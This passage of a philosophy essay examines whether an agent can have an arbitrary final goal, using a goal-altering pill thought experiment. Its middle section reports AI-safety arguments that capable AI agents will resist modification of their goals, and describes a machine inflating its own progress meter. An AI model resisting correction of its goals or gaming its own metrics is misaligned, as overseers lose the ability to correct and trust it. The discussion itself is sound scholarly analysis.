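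If the thesis is true, the description of the pill may contain a contradiction. The pill was supposed to change what the taker wants without changing her beliefs. But if wanting to count grass involves believing that it would be good to count grass, the pill would have to give her that new belief too, and if the belief were false, someone might correct it.

The counter could perhaps simply believe that counting grass is good in itself. Her goal would still be arbitrary, because this belief doesn't give her a further reason for it. But if such a belief is enough to satisfy the guise of the good, the thesis rules out hardly any goals, since anybody with a strange goal could believe the same about it. Anscombe's stricter version does rule out the counter's goal, but to defend it we would need to know what the real forms of good are and why a total number of blades isn't among them.

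Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, denies that wanting something involves judging it desirable. He begins with the reasons for thinking that it does. Suppose a cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will improve it. Davidson noticed that nothing interesting follows from combining "the cook improves the taste" with "sage will improve the taste". To reach a conclusion in favour of adding sage, we have to express the cook's desire as a judgement, for example that it is desirable to improve the taste. If the desire is that judgement, then whenever it moves the cook to act, he acts for a reason.

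Velleman replies that a young child wants things long before it has any idea that something can be worth wanting. It would be hard to teach this idea to a child who had no wants to correct. A supporter of the thesis can retreat to saying that perhaps the child regards a biscuit *as* good without having a belief about goodness, much as someone who believes that it is raining regards this as true without a second belief about truth.

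Velleman accepts this way of talking but says it proves too little. Someone who daydreams about having won the lottery also regards it as true, within the daydream. Her belief that it is raining is different because she will give it up if the evidence goes against it. By the same standard, a desire would be a judgement about what is good only if the person who has it regulated it by evidence about what is good. Velleman thinks we instead regulate desires by what is attainable. The counter can want to finish the park this week, but she can only wish she had counted the lawn the council paved over last year.

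If Velleman is right, the pill can work as described. The counter could agree with her critics that the total is worthless and still add to it.

Velleman gives two examples of people who want what they think is bad. One is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who responds to his defeat by saying "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had earlier made sense of this line by suggesting that Satan might condemn good as impotent, slavish and inglorious, and value the liberty he keeps by refusing to submit. Velleman answers that such a Satan still pursues liberty and glory, which are goods, and calls him "rather sappy". He thinks a properly satanic Satan would want evil while rightly judging it unworthy of approval.

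Velleman's other example is a man in despair who keeps the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He isn't trying to feel better. If he thought smashing things was good for someone in his state, he would avoid it, because he has given up on doing anything good. Velleman says the man's despair is part of his reason as well as his motive, since it makes sense for someone in despair to do worthless things.

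Raz (2016) argues in *The Guise of the Bad* that, to the extent that people can act this way, they do not contradict the thesis. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, uses Kierkegaard's concept of demonic despair to enlist Kierkegaard and Anscombe against Velleman. A defender of the thesis could say that the man with the crockery sees something honest or fitting in a broken plate, and this is hard to disprove.

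Even if Velleman is right about Satan and the man in despair, the grass counter is harder to understand than either. Satan has lost a war and the man has had a profound disappointment, so we can follow how each came to want what he does. We know that the counter wants grass counted because she swallowed a pill, but that doesn't help us see the attraction. She is more like people in a playful mood, another of Velleman's examples, who want things that they think have no particular value. But people know playful moods from experience and expect them to pass, whereas nobody has been in a mood that lasts until death and leaves room for nothing else.

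Kieran Setiya, another critic of the thesis, focuses mainly on what it is to act for a reason. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) he argues that a person who acts for a reason must have a belief about what explains her action, but need not believe that the explanation counts in its favour. The grass-counter can say that she is crossing the path because there is uncounted grass on the other side. This is a true explanation of what she is doing, but she doesn't need to think that it counts in favour of crossing.

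### Aims that every agent has

Velleman still thinks there are limits on what an agent can be like. The man in despair doesn't care about the good, but he does care about doing what makes sense, and Velleman says someone who lacked this concern too could not act for reasons at all. He therefore accepts a form of constitutivism, the view that certain aims or standards come with being an agent, much as aiming at checkmate comes with playing chess. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, credits the view's influence mostly to Velleman and Christine Korsgaard, though he opposes it. If constitutivism is true, we may be able to learn which final goals an agent could have, or could rationally have, by working out what it takes to act.

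In later work Velleman develops his version into the claim that agents aim to understand themselves. Each of us tends to do what we can make sense of, given what we know about our own wants, habits and feelings. The counter can make sense of what she does much more easily than people with mixed motives can. She knows that she wants grass counted, so she understands why she goes to a lawn, but she would not understand why she had gone to a concert.

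Velleman's view causes a problem for the stipulation that counting grass is her *only* final goal. If every agent aims to make sense of herself, a pill that removed this aim with all the others would leave no agent behind. To remain an agent, she needs this aim as well as counting. This changes very little about her life, because both aims lead her to do the same things.

Korsgaard demands more, arguing in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that a person makes herself into a unified agent by acting on principles. If she only ever followed her strongest impulse, there would be movements but no agent performing them. On this view, she must act for reasons that she would be prepared to apply again in similar cases. The grass counter easily meets this requirement, since her policy is to count grass whenever she can.

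The counter's unity may still be the wrong kind. Korsgaard takes from Plato the figure of the tyrannical soul, a person whose life is organised but who is completely ruled by one obsession. The counter resembles him. She is intelligent enough to step back from her wish to count and ask whether to act on it, but the pill has already fixed the answer. Korsgaard also holds, though, that a defective thing can still belong to its kind, as a house that lets in the rain is still a house. By the same reasoning, the counter is still an agent, though a defective one. To show that the counter must also care about other people, Korsgaard needs her argument about valuing humanity, which faces the difficulty that the coherent Caligula raised.

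Michael Smith reaches a stronger conclusion. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he says that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational, meaning that she had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones, and deliberated correctly. Deliberating correctly includes making her desires fit together by looking for general desires that would explain and justify the particular ones. Smith claims that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would not, he says, there are no reasons for action. On this view, if most people would not end up wanting to count grass however much they learned and reflected, the grass-counter is not fully rational.

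Smith discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich however much it harms other people. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance for trusting his own opinion over almost everyone else's without good grounds. The same accusation would be fair against a grass counter who claimed that everybody had reason to count grass, but she can want the grass counted without having any opinion about that. Her desires also fit together, since one general desire explains all the others. Unless reasoning can revise final ends in some other way, she could deliberate as Smith recommends and keep the same final end, which is a reason to doubt that fully rational agents would converge in their desires.

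Even if they would, Smith's argument shows only that she isn't fully rational. No actual person is fully rational by his definition, which requires having all the relevant true beliefs. He could have a good argument that the counter's goal is a failure of reason and still admit that the pill would produce exactly the person described.

### "I am happy being a shmagent"

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anybody should care about the standards that come with being an agent. Suppose Korsgaard convinces someone that a person who doesn't aim to unify herself is not an agent. He can reply that he is happy to be a shmagent, which is very similar to an agent but lacks that aim. *New Shmagency Worries* explains the objection with shmess, an invented game like chess but with slightly different rules or aims. Knowing that chess players must aim at checkmate doesn't help someone much in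 choosing between the two games, because she still needs a reason to play chess.

The counter could make the same reply to Velleman, Korsgaard or Smith. If one of them proved that nothing with her aims can be an agent, we would need another word for her, but she would still set the alarm, take the bus and count, and she would be just as hard to persuade to stop. An argument about what "agent" means can't show that such a creature is impossible.

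Constitutivists most often reply that agency is inescapable. Whoever asks "Why should I be an agent?" is looking for a reason and thinking about what to do, and only agents do that. The shmagent therefore cannot ask the question without accepting the standards he claims to reject. Enoch is unconvinced, since someone who cannot stop playing chess may still wonder whether he has any reason to try to win.

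The reply from inescapability also depends on what we mean by an agent. In a thin sense, an agent is anything that pursues goals and thinks about how to reach them. Anyone who asks for reasons must be an agent in this sense, but so is the counter, and being one doesn't restrict what she may want. In a richer sense, an agent also has to govern herself as Korsgaard describes, or respect other people. This might exclude the counter, but if it does, agency in this sense isn't inescapable, because she escaped it by swallowing a pill. A constitutivist therefore needs a single sense of agency that is both inescapable and rich enough to rule out her goal.

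Some constitutivists think they don't need to rely on inescapability. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the standards of agency get their authority, and so have overestimated Enoch's objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a citizen may have to obey his country's laws without having any reason to be a citizen of that country rather than another. If this is right, the shmagent's question doesn't harm constitutivism. But it also means that reasons that apply only to agents don't apply to the counter if she really is a shmagent.

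If Korsgaard is right, the standards of agency apply to the woman while she decides whether to take the pill, because she is still fully an agent. She can object that the pill would stop her from governing herself. Once she has swallowed it, that objection may no longer apply to her.

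## Would an agent choose to have its goals fixed?

Question (c) was whether someone with ordinary wants would choose to become the counter. Most people would refuse unless they got something in return. Writers on artificial agents have generalised from refusals like this, arguing that almost any agent has a reason to keep its goal, whatever that goal is, and so the counter would guard hers as carefully as other people guard theirs.

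### Gandhi and the murder pill

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. Someone offers him a pill that he knows will alter his brain and make him want to kill. If he takes it, he will want people dead and still have his intelligence and reputation, and some people will die. He will very likely refuse because, when he makes the choice, he wants them to live.

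Once the pill had worked, he would be pleased with each murder. But that pleasure gives him no more reason to take the pill now than some other killer's pleasure would.

Expected utility theory treats taking a pill that changes an agent's goals like any other action. Taking it changes the probabilities of outcomes, because the agent will behave differently afterward, but she evaluates those outcomes using the utilities she has when she chooses. Her future goals matter to the calculation only because they help her predict what she will do.

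The argument for goal preservation is that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present final goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all systems able to improve themselves will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reasons that an agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later. He applies this only to final goals, not to the plans that serve them. The counter will drop her plan to start with the park if she hears that the mowers are coming to the cricket ground first.

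Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults have good reason to fill in a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. The counter would likewise protect her goal without necessarily being fond or proud of it. She refuses the antidote for the same reason she carries string, which is that it helps her achieve the goal.

She may even care more about keeping her goal than about staying alive. Suppose a surgeon lets her choose between dying while an exact duplicate takes over the counting and living on with her old wants restored. She would choose the duplicate. Bostrom says much the same about software agents, which can copy themselves and so may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. People usually find this strange because survival is one of the things they want for its own sake.

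Yudkowsky and colleagues expect most goals to survive an agent's reflection, but only as long as the agent correctly predicts the effects of modifying itself. For example, Gandhi would take a pill that would make him want to murder people if he thought it was an aspirin.

### Two refusals

Imagine a teacher whose only final goal (V) is that children learn to read. Someone offers her a pill that would replace V with the goal of counting lawns (T). If she refuses, she will teach 100 children and count no lawns. If she accepts, she will count 1,000 lawns and still teach 10 children, because she will need wages to live on.

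| Goal she acts on | Children taught (V) | Lawns counted (T) |
|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 0 |
| T | 10 | 1,000 |

She compares 100 children with 10 and refuses. The lawns have a utility of 0 for her, so even a million of them wouldn't change her decision.

Suppose someone now slips the pill into her coffee, and the next morning a doctor offers her the antidote. She compares 1,000 lawns with none and refuses again, though nothing about the children or the lawns has changed. We can infer from her refusals which goal she had on each day, but not which goal is better. The fact that 1,000 is more than 100 doesn't settle this either, because the units are different. If we measured T in blades of grass instead of lawns, the figure would be in the billions, but the counting would be no more worthwhile.

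Because we agree with Gandhi, it is easy to overlook that he judges the pill by his current goals. A murderer who loves his work would, for the same reason, refuse a pill that made him peaceful. Most people's horror at the grass pill is therefore no evidence against counting grass. We should expect it from anyone who wants something else, and a grass counter should feel the same horror when imagining becoming a teacher.

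### Would it be irrational to let a goal go?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing the ends themselves for reasons). The argument for goal preservation uses only means-rationality, but they say an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

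In an example from a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She doesn't fail on either day, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

A critic in the same discussion replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays half painted. The critic says Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't be unless she presses it. The paper's answer is that means-rationality allows her to set herself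 up to fail at a goal, provided she no longer has that goal when she fails.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. She is irrational because she rejects a means she believes necessary while she still intends to paint the wall. Failing to reach a goal doesn't by itself make someone irrational, since bad luck can cause that. Ronya is harder to criticise, probably because most people want cake only for as long as they feel like eating it. If she loses her appetite, nothing she cared about has gone wrong. Southan himself concedes that cake isn't the best example.

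How strong the reason for goal preservation is therefore depends on what the agent's goal is about. We can write V₀ for the goal an agent has today, V_t for the goal it will have at a later time t, and s_t for the state of the world at that time. An agent might try to maximise

Σ V₀(s_t)

which judges the whole future by today's goal. Or it might try to maximise

Σ V_t(s_t)

which judges each moment by whatever goal it has at that moment. An agent of the former sort refuses the pill. An agent of the latter sort should look for a pill that makes it want something very easy, such as for the sky to stay above the ground. Southan says that his argument doesn't assume that agents are like this, because he claims only that abandoning a goal is permissible, not that it satisfies anything. He also accepts that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it.

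The counter wants as many blades as possible counted over her whole life, whatever she may come to want later. She judges the future by V₀, so even if Southan and his colleagues are right that she would break no rule by taking the antidote, she would still have a reason to refuse it and none to accept.

### When giving up a goal serves it

The teacher refused the pill because 90 fewer people would learn to read if she took it. If a donor promised to have 150 children taught to read as soon as she swallowed it, she would swallow it. The parent who takes the grass pill to free her kidnapped children reasons the same way. Each would get more of what she wants now by giving up her goals than by keeping them.

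Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, disputes Müller and Cannon's claim that a very intelligent machine would rethink a pointless goal, and gives an extreme case. A machine kidnaps a less powerful one that wants only paperclips, reads the captive's goal from its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the kidnapper will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

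The captive obeys because it wants paperclips. Afterwards it will not care whether the heap survives, so it has to rely on the kidnapper's word. But even if it thinks the kidnapper has only a one-in-a-million chance of keeping the promise, it can expect 10¹¹ paperclips from obeying and almost none from refusing.

Häggström adds that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Roughly, an agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as though it were deciding how all agents that reason the same way will respond. If kidnappers can predict that such agents never give in, they have nothing to gain from threatening one. Someone who accepts this theory might therefore think that the paperclip machine should refuse.

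Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may intentionally change its final goals, one of which is social signalling. Suppose the counter wants access to a private estate with 500 lawns, and offers to repair the owner's walls afterwards, which would take her as long as counting 50 lawns. The owner refuses because he can see that she will have no reason to do the repairs once she has counted the grass. If she could take a pill that made keeping her promises a second final goal, and prove to him that she had taken it, she would come out 450 lawns ahead. Her goal of counting grass therefore gives her a reason to add the second goal, even though she will later give up 50 lawns for nothing in return.

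Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such a bargain normally requires three things: the agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it wants. For threats, which work the same way as promises, they quote Omohundro's example of an agent that acquires a taste for revenge, even though taking revenge would harm it, and lets a possible attacker know. They also point out that if an agent can change her goals at will, the owner can't rely on her fear of a bad reputation, because after cheating him she could win over the next owner with another visible change.

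Miller and colleagues expect an agent that is far stronger than everyone around it to keep its goal unchanged. But they think an agent among many equals competing to survive might trade away almost all of its original goal, a little at a time.

Bostrom's next exception is social preferences. Other people may care what the agent wants. The counter's aunt, for example, might leave her a golf course only if she comes to love opera for its own sake. An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. A man who isn't compassionate may want to become compassionate for its own sake. He would take a compassion pill without any bribe, because he already wants to be compassionate. The full-strength grass pill removes wants of this kind along with all the others.

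The last exception involves storage. A goal takes up memory, and a part of it that will almost never affect a decision may not be worth the space. If the counter remembered a long set of rules for counting grass on the Moon, she could forget them and use the space for maps.

An agent that cheats its own scorekeeping need not be another exception. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine with an internal meter that records its progress towards some goal. The machine finds it can push the reading up directly. They say that it has not changed its goal, and that we were wrong about what the goal was. Similarly, if the grass counter sat at home pressing the button on her tally counter, we should conclude that she had wanted a high number on the dial and had never wanted grass counted.

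Even Gandhi might take the murder pill in some circumstances. erratio, a contributor to LessWrong, asks whether anything could persuade him, and supposes that a serial killer is hiding under his bed, or that only he can kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous machine. The answer depends on what Gandhi wants. If he wants as few people as possible to die by violence, he should weigh the murders he would commit against the deaths he would prevent, and might take the pill. If he wants never to kill anyone himself, he should refuse, however many people the machine would kill. The original example didn't distinguish these goals because the pill defeats both there.

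People change their final goals without any of these bargains. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and predicts that she will come to value it for its own sake, though she may not yet care much about the child or even like children. He suggests that she might want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or that she might want to be a parent and the change comes with the role. The argument for goal preservation assumes an agent that knows precisely what its final goals are, but Bostrom thinks people often let theirs drift because they don't know this.

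### Keeping a goal and fixing it

Gandhi could sensibly refuse both a pill that would make him want to kill and a pill that would keep him peaceful for good, whatever he later learned. Refusing the first preserves his goal for now, but he would have to take the second to fix it.

An agent with one goal and no doubts has some reason to fix it. The counter, for example, would no longer need to check her coffee for antidotes, but she would also lose every bargain that requires her to change. If the paperclip machine had fixed its goal, it could not have obeyed the kidnapper and would have lost 10¹⁷ paperclips. However, a kidnapper who could read its source code would see that threats were useless and might not bother to make them. Whether such an agent would benefit from fixing its goal depends on whether it is more likely to meet people offering good bargains or people making threats that they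 would drop if they knew it could not change.

Doubt makes the choice harder. Suppose a campaigner is 70% sure that her cause is the right one to give her life to. If she fixes her devotion to it, she will achieve 100 units of value if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Her expected value is therefore

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

If she stays open to changing her mind, she will achieve 90. This is less than 100 because she will spend some time reconsidering, and more than 70 because she will usually notice if the cause is a mistake. But while she stays open, something other than good reasoning could change her values, such as flattery, exhaustion or a clever propagandist. Let d be the probability that this happens, and suppose that she then achieves nothing. Staying open is worth 90 × (1 − d), so fixing is better only if

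70 > 90 × (1 − d)

which means that d must be greater than 2/9, or about 22%.

The threshold changes quickly with her confidence. If she is only 50% sure, the risk of corruption must be above 44% before fixing is worthwhile, but if she is 90% sure, any risk is enough. How long she has to stay open also matters. A 1% chance of corruption each year adds up to about 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. An agent that expects to live for a very long time therefore has a stronger reason to fix its goals than a person with the same yearly risk.

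She could also wait. If she spends ten years thinking, the chance that nothing corrupts her values is about 90%. Suppose she is then 95% sure of whatever cause she has settled on, and fixes that. Ignoring what she loses during those ten years, her expected value is about 0.9 × 95, or 86, which is better than fixing now. But if a propagandist has corrupted her values by then, she will feel just as sure, so she won't be able to tell, and she will fix the wrong cause.

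Yudkowsky and colleagues see danger both in fixing a machine's values and in changing them at random. They say that if someone had given a machine the explicit values of 1800, it might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They call static moral values clearly undesirable, but think most random changes would be even worse: "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." They suggest that a machine might do what we would have told it to do if we had known everything it knows and could have considered many more moral arguments. Its particular values could then change, and only the way of revising them would stay fixed.

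### What "right" could mean for the counter

The campaigner's calculation assumes she is 70% sure that her cause is the right one. It isn't clear what the counter would mean if she said the same about counting grass. She could doubt her method, because a botanist might show her that she has been missing the seedlings. But to doubt that counting is the right thing to want, she would need something to judge it by, and since taking the pill she has only the count. By that standard, counting grass is certainly the best goal. If she used the campaigner's figures, she would compare 100 with at most 90 and fix her goal, however small the risk of corruption.

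Someone who thinks, as Parfit does, that facts give us reasons for our final goals could change the counter's calculation by valuing what her counting achieves at 0. On this view, fixing the goal guarantees that she will waste her life. The counter could understand this claim and even believe it, but it would give her no motive to leave her goal open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disagreement about a madman. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to intend what his desires call for, and a value-based theory presumably does not, but he will probably do the same thing whichever theory is true.

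We could give the counter a standard by changing her goal to counting grass until she finds something worthier by some measure, and then doing that instead. Häggström says that an agent that behaves like this never had the goal of simply counting grass. It really wants to do well by the measure, and counting grass was its best guess at how. Such an agent can be 70% sure that counting is right, but it can't be 70% sure that the measure is right unless it has a further standard for judging measures.

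Most people have many final goals and can use some of them to question others. A campaigner who sees that her cause is making her cruel to her children cares about this apart from the cause. This gives her a reason to stay open to changing her goals, which the counter lacks. An agent with a single arbitrary goal therefore has a stronger case for fixing it than most of us have for fixing goals such as love or justice.

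### A pill that makes you more intelligent

Nick Land, a philosopher who rejects the orthogonality thesis, thinks the murder pill case is too easy because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do to his values. Land imagines instead offering Gandhi a pill that will greatly increase his intelligence but may also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't know in advance what the changes would be, because only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning that leads to them.

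Land calls the desire to take it "the will-to-think". He says Gandhi has only two options, and the choice between them depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer except "no" is self-destructively contradictory. Part of his argument is that we can't agree to think about whether to think without having already decided in favour of thinking.

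This doesn't show that refusing the pill is contradictory. A patient can use her present judgement to decide against a brain operation with unpredictable effects. Relying on that judgement doesn't commit her to trusting whatever a surgeon might turn her mind into.

The counter can answer Land's question without any contradiction. Suppose she would count 10 million blades in the rest of her life as she is, 30 million if she were more intelligent and still wanted to, and none if the pill changed her goal. If the probability of a change is p, she should take the pill when

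30 × (1 − p) > 10

that is, when p is less than two thirds. She trusts intelligence as far as it gets grass counted and no further. If she could fix her goal beforehand, p would fall to zero, and she could take Land's pill without any worry about her goal.

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, objects that the choice is not binary, as Land treats it. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, to better understand what preserving his values would mean. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions before applying any of them to his own values.

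Jessica Taylor, whose review of Land's writings prompted Dai's objection, agrees that Land is overconfident, but she thinks Dai's alternatives don't avoid the problem. She says that the pill is unrealistic, but that thinking does make people smarter, and thinking hard about metaethics will in practice change a person's values. On this view, if Gandhi followed Dai's advice, he would be taking a slow version of Land's pill. Dai replies that studying metaethics need not change a person's values, because some people study it, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have. He thinks these people are overconfident too, but says their example shows that we don't know whether thinking correctly about metaethics must change a person's values.

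Taylor is right that Gandhi can't both investigate his values and be sure of keeping them. Dai's way is still safer than the pill, because Gandhi can stop after each stage and examine what has changed, using the values he has at that point. This protects him from suddenly becoming a murderer. It protects him less against a long series of small changes, each of which he approves, that leaves him with values he would have rejected at the start.

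People like the campaigner may have stayed open because they hoped better thinking would change their values. Land's pill is frightening because they can't tell, before taking it, whether it would correct their values or corrupt them.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard the man who asks for her consent as only his corrupted later self.

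This young man leaves his ideals free to change, but tries to make sure that his later wants can't affect the land. A pill that fixed his socialism would also keep the land for the peasants, and he would still be glad about it at fifty. He gives up less with the document, because it restricts only one decision and he can go on learning about everything else.

The young man is right to take precautions if we judge by what he wants, but he is robbing a family of its income if we judge by what he may want in middle age. The middle-aged man would gladly bind the young one if he could, using the same argument, and the young man has the advantage only because he acts first.

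By calling his later self corrupted, the young man has also decided in advance that he could have no good reason to change his mind. But suppose he learns at forty-five that peasants on neighbouring estates lost their new plots to moneylenders within five years. He may now want to keep the land and rent it to them cheaply. The young man wanted to help the peasants, so he would surely have wanted to know this. He could have asked his wife for a better promise, to refuse if he had merely grown fond of his income but to consent if he brought evidence that would have convinced him when he was young. She would then protect his final goal and leave him free to change the means.

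No such test is available if his final goal changes. He might come to believe, after years of honest thought, that he owes more to his own children than to strangers. He would say he had learned something, while his younger self would have said he had lost his ideals. His wife can't decide which of them is right unless there is a standard that doesn't depend on what either of them wants.

She also has to decide whom she made the promise to. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, so she might expect that her husband can release her. But if she accepts what the young man told her, only the young man could release her, and he is no longer there to ask. If she thinks the man in front of her is still the person she promised, then he is a landowner who has changed his mind, and he can release her.

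## What happens when people try to imagine having other final goals?

The young Russian nobleman predicted what he would want in middle age well enough to draw up a document against it. But he seems to have pictured his later self from outside, as a landowner asking for his estates back, without imagining what it would be like to want them. Question (b) was whether someone can imagine living with a different final goal from the inside.

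### Describing, acting and caring

Imagining that the counter wants only to count grass takes little more than understanding the words. You can also imagine acting on her goal by getting up at five, stretching string across the lawn and working along the rows. It is harder to imagine caring about the count as she does, because everything else must stop mattering to you while you imagine it.

Suppose a hospital calls the counter halfway through a row to say that her sister has pneumonia. She has no desire to go, and wonders whether a funeral would take a morning away from her counting. People who imagine this scene usually picture themselves wanting to go to the hospital and resisting so they can keep counting. They have imagined taking the weaker pill, which leaves their other wants in place.

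The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* explains a related distinction that the philosopher Richard Moran drew in 1994 between hypothetical and dramatic imagining. In hypothetical imagining, we assume that something is true and work out what would follow. In dramatic imagining, we try on a perspective, as if rehearsing a part. Moran's example is a version of *Macbeth* in which the murder of Duncan is unfortunate only because it interferes with Macbeth's sleep. We can easily work out what a man who saw the murder that way would do next, but it is much harder to see it that way ourselves, even briefly.

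Our values get into dramatic imagining because we use our own reactions to do it. To find out how someone would feel at a deathbed, we imagine the deathbed and notice how we feel. Franzén (2021), in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, says that when we engage with a story we partly leave behind our beliefs about the world but keep our emotional attitudes. A reader can set aside her belief that dragons don't exist, but she is still horrified if a dragon eats a child. Connolly compares readers to the props in a game of make-believe. When children agree that tree stumps are bears, a real stump behind a bush is a bear in the game. In the same way, a reader's real feelings become part of the story's world. If you feel a pang when the hospital rings, you are likely to imagine that the counter feels one too.

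You can correct for this by reminding yourself that she wouldn't feel it. But you would be inferring that from the description of the pill, so you would again be imagining her from outside.

### Stories that call an evil act good

Philosophers have studied a similar difficulty in readers of fiction, which they call imaginative resistance. *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (Weatherson 2004) discusses cases where an author seems unable to make something true in a story just by writing it. In its best-known example, Jack and Jill hold up traffic by arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver called Craig shoots them both, and the cars drive on over their bodies. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else.

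Readers readily accept the argument, the traffic and the gun, but not the last sentence. In *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance*, Liao and Gendler separate several puzzles about this reaction. One is why readers have trouble imagining that Craig was right. Another is why they don't accept it as true even in the story, when they accept the rest. Readers tend to conclude only that the narrator thinks Craig was right.

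Weatherson's explanation is that readers are unable to imagine everything the story describes. Some facts hold because of more basic ones. If an act is right, something about what happened makes it right. Once we know about the traffic and the shooting, nothing in the story could make the killing right, so the last sentence has nothing to support it. The same thing happens where morality isn't involved. In another of his stories, Don Quixote's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is exactly like an ordinary knife. A television has to do certain things, and nothing in the story does them.

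Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argues that readers who resist imagining something are mainly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine it. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and thinks readers can follow it by attending to different parts at different times. If so, the impossibility of a claim isn't enough to stop people imagining it. She thinks readers resist a story like Craig's because they feel the author is asking them to apply its outlook to real people. She later accepted that the classic cases do involve an impossibility, but still traced that impossibility to the reader's unwillingness.

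Unwillingness probably isn't the whole explanation, because readers have no reason to fear that imagining a knife is a television would corrupt them. If we offered readers £1,000 to succeed, those who had only been unwilling could start trying, but the money wouldn't help anyone see how the knife could be a television. Craig's case is harder to judge. Some readers would claim the money, and we would have to ask whether they had imagined that he was right or only a world where everybody says he was.

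The grass counter helps us further separate the two explanations. Few people would refuse to imagine her for fear of coming to care about grass themselves. If they still can't imagine caring only about counting grass, unwillingness is a poor explanation. Unwillingness better explains why someone might stop short of imagining Caligula's pleasure in torture.

Her story also differs from Craig's in what readers have to accept. Most will accept it if it ends, "She counted until she died, and never wanted anything else." If it ends, "So she had lived better than anyone in the town," many will reply that this is only what the narrator thinks. To imagine being the counter, we need only imagine wanting what she wants, unless the guise of the good is true, meaning that wanting something involves seeing good in it. In that case, trying to imagine her wants from the inside would bring back some of the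 difficulty readers have with Craig's story.

Even without that thesis, Gregory Currie's view gives us reason to expect difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one kind of imagining is related to desire as ordinary imagining is related to belief. On his view, we can imagine believing almost anything, but we can imaginatively desire something only if a desire we really have supports it. If he is right, someone with no interest in counting could describe the counter in detail and still never imagine, from the inside, wanting what she wants.

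Audiences seem to do better than this when they side with Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug manufacturer in *Breaking Bad*. Currie could answer that they really want clever people to outwit their enemies, and that this desire supports the imagined one. Someone imagining the counter can also draw on a real desire, such as the wish to complete something, as when finishing a jigsaw. But the counter doesn't count in order to complete anything, so the imaginer has given her a further reason for counting, which the description of the pill rules out.

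Some philosophers, including Edmund Dain in *Sympathy for the Devil* (2020), deny that there is a special puzzle here. Kathleen Stock argued in 2005 that readers resist such stories only because they lack a suitable context. They balk at a story in which a mother, Giselda, does right to kill her baby because it is a girl, but they balk less if they learn that every girl in the town will grow up in unspeakable slavery. Weatherson replies that such stories contain an unwritten clause, "that's all", which excludes further explanations. The pill example has the same clause, so we can't make the grass counter easier to imagine by supposing that she is saving a rare grass from extinction.

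People also differ a good deal in how strongly they resist fiction with deviant moralities. Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the Unimaginable*, developed a questionnaire to measure this resistance. The answers were highly consistent (a reliability of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but the questionnaire relies on people's own reports of what they can imagine. In experiments by Liao and colleagues (2014), resistance also depended on genre, so readers may accept a claim in an Aztec myth that they would reject in a realistic story.

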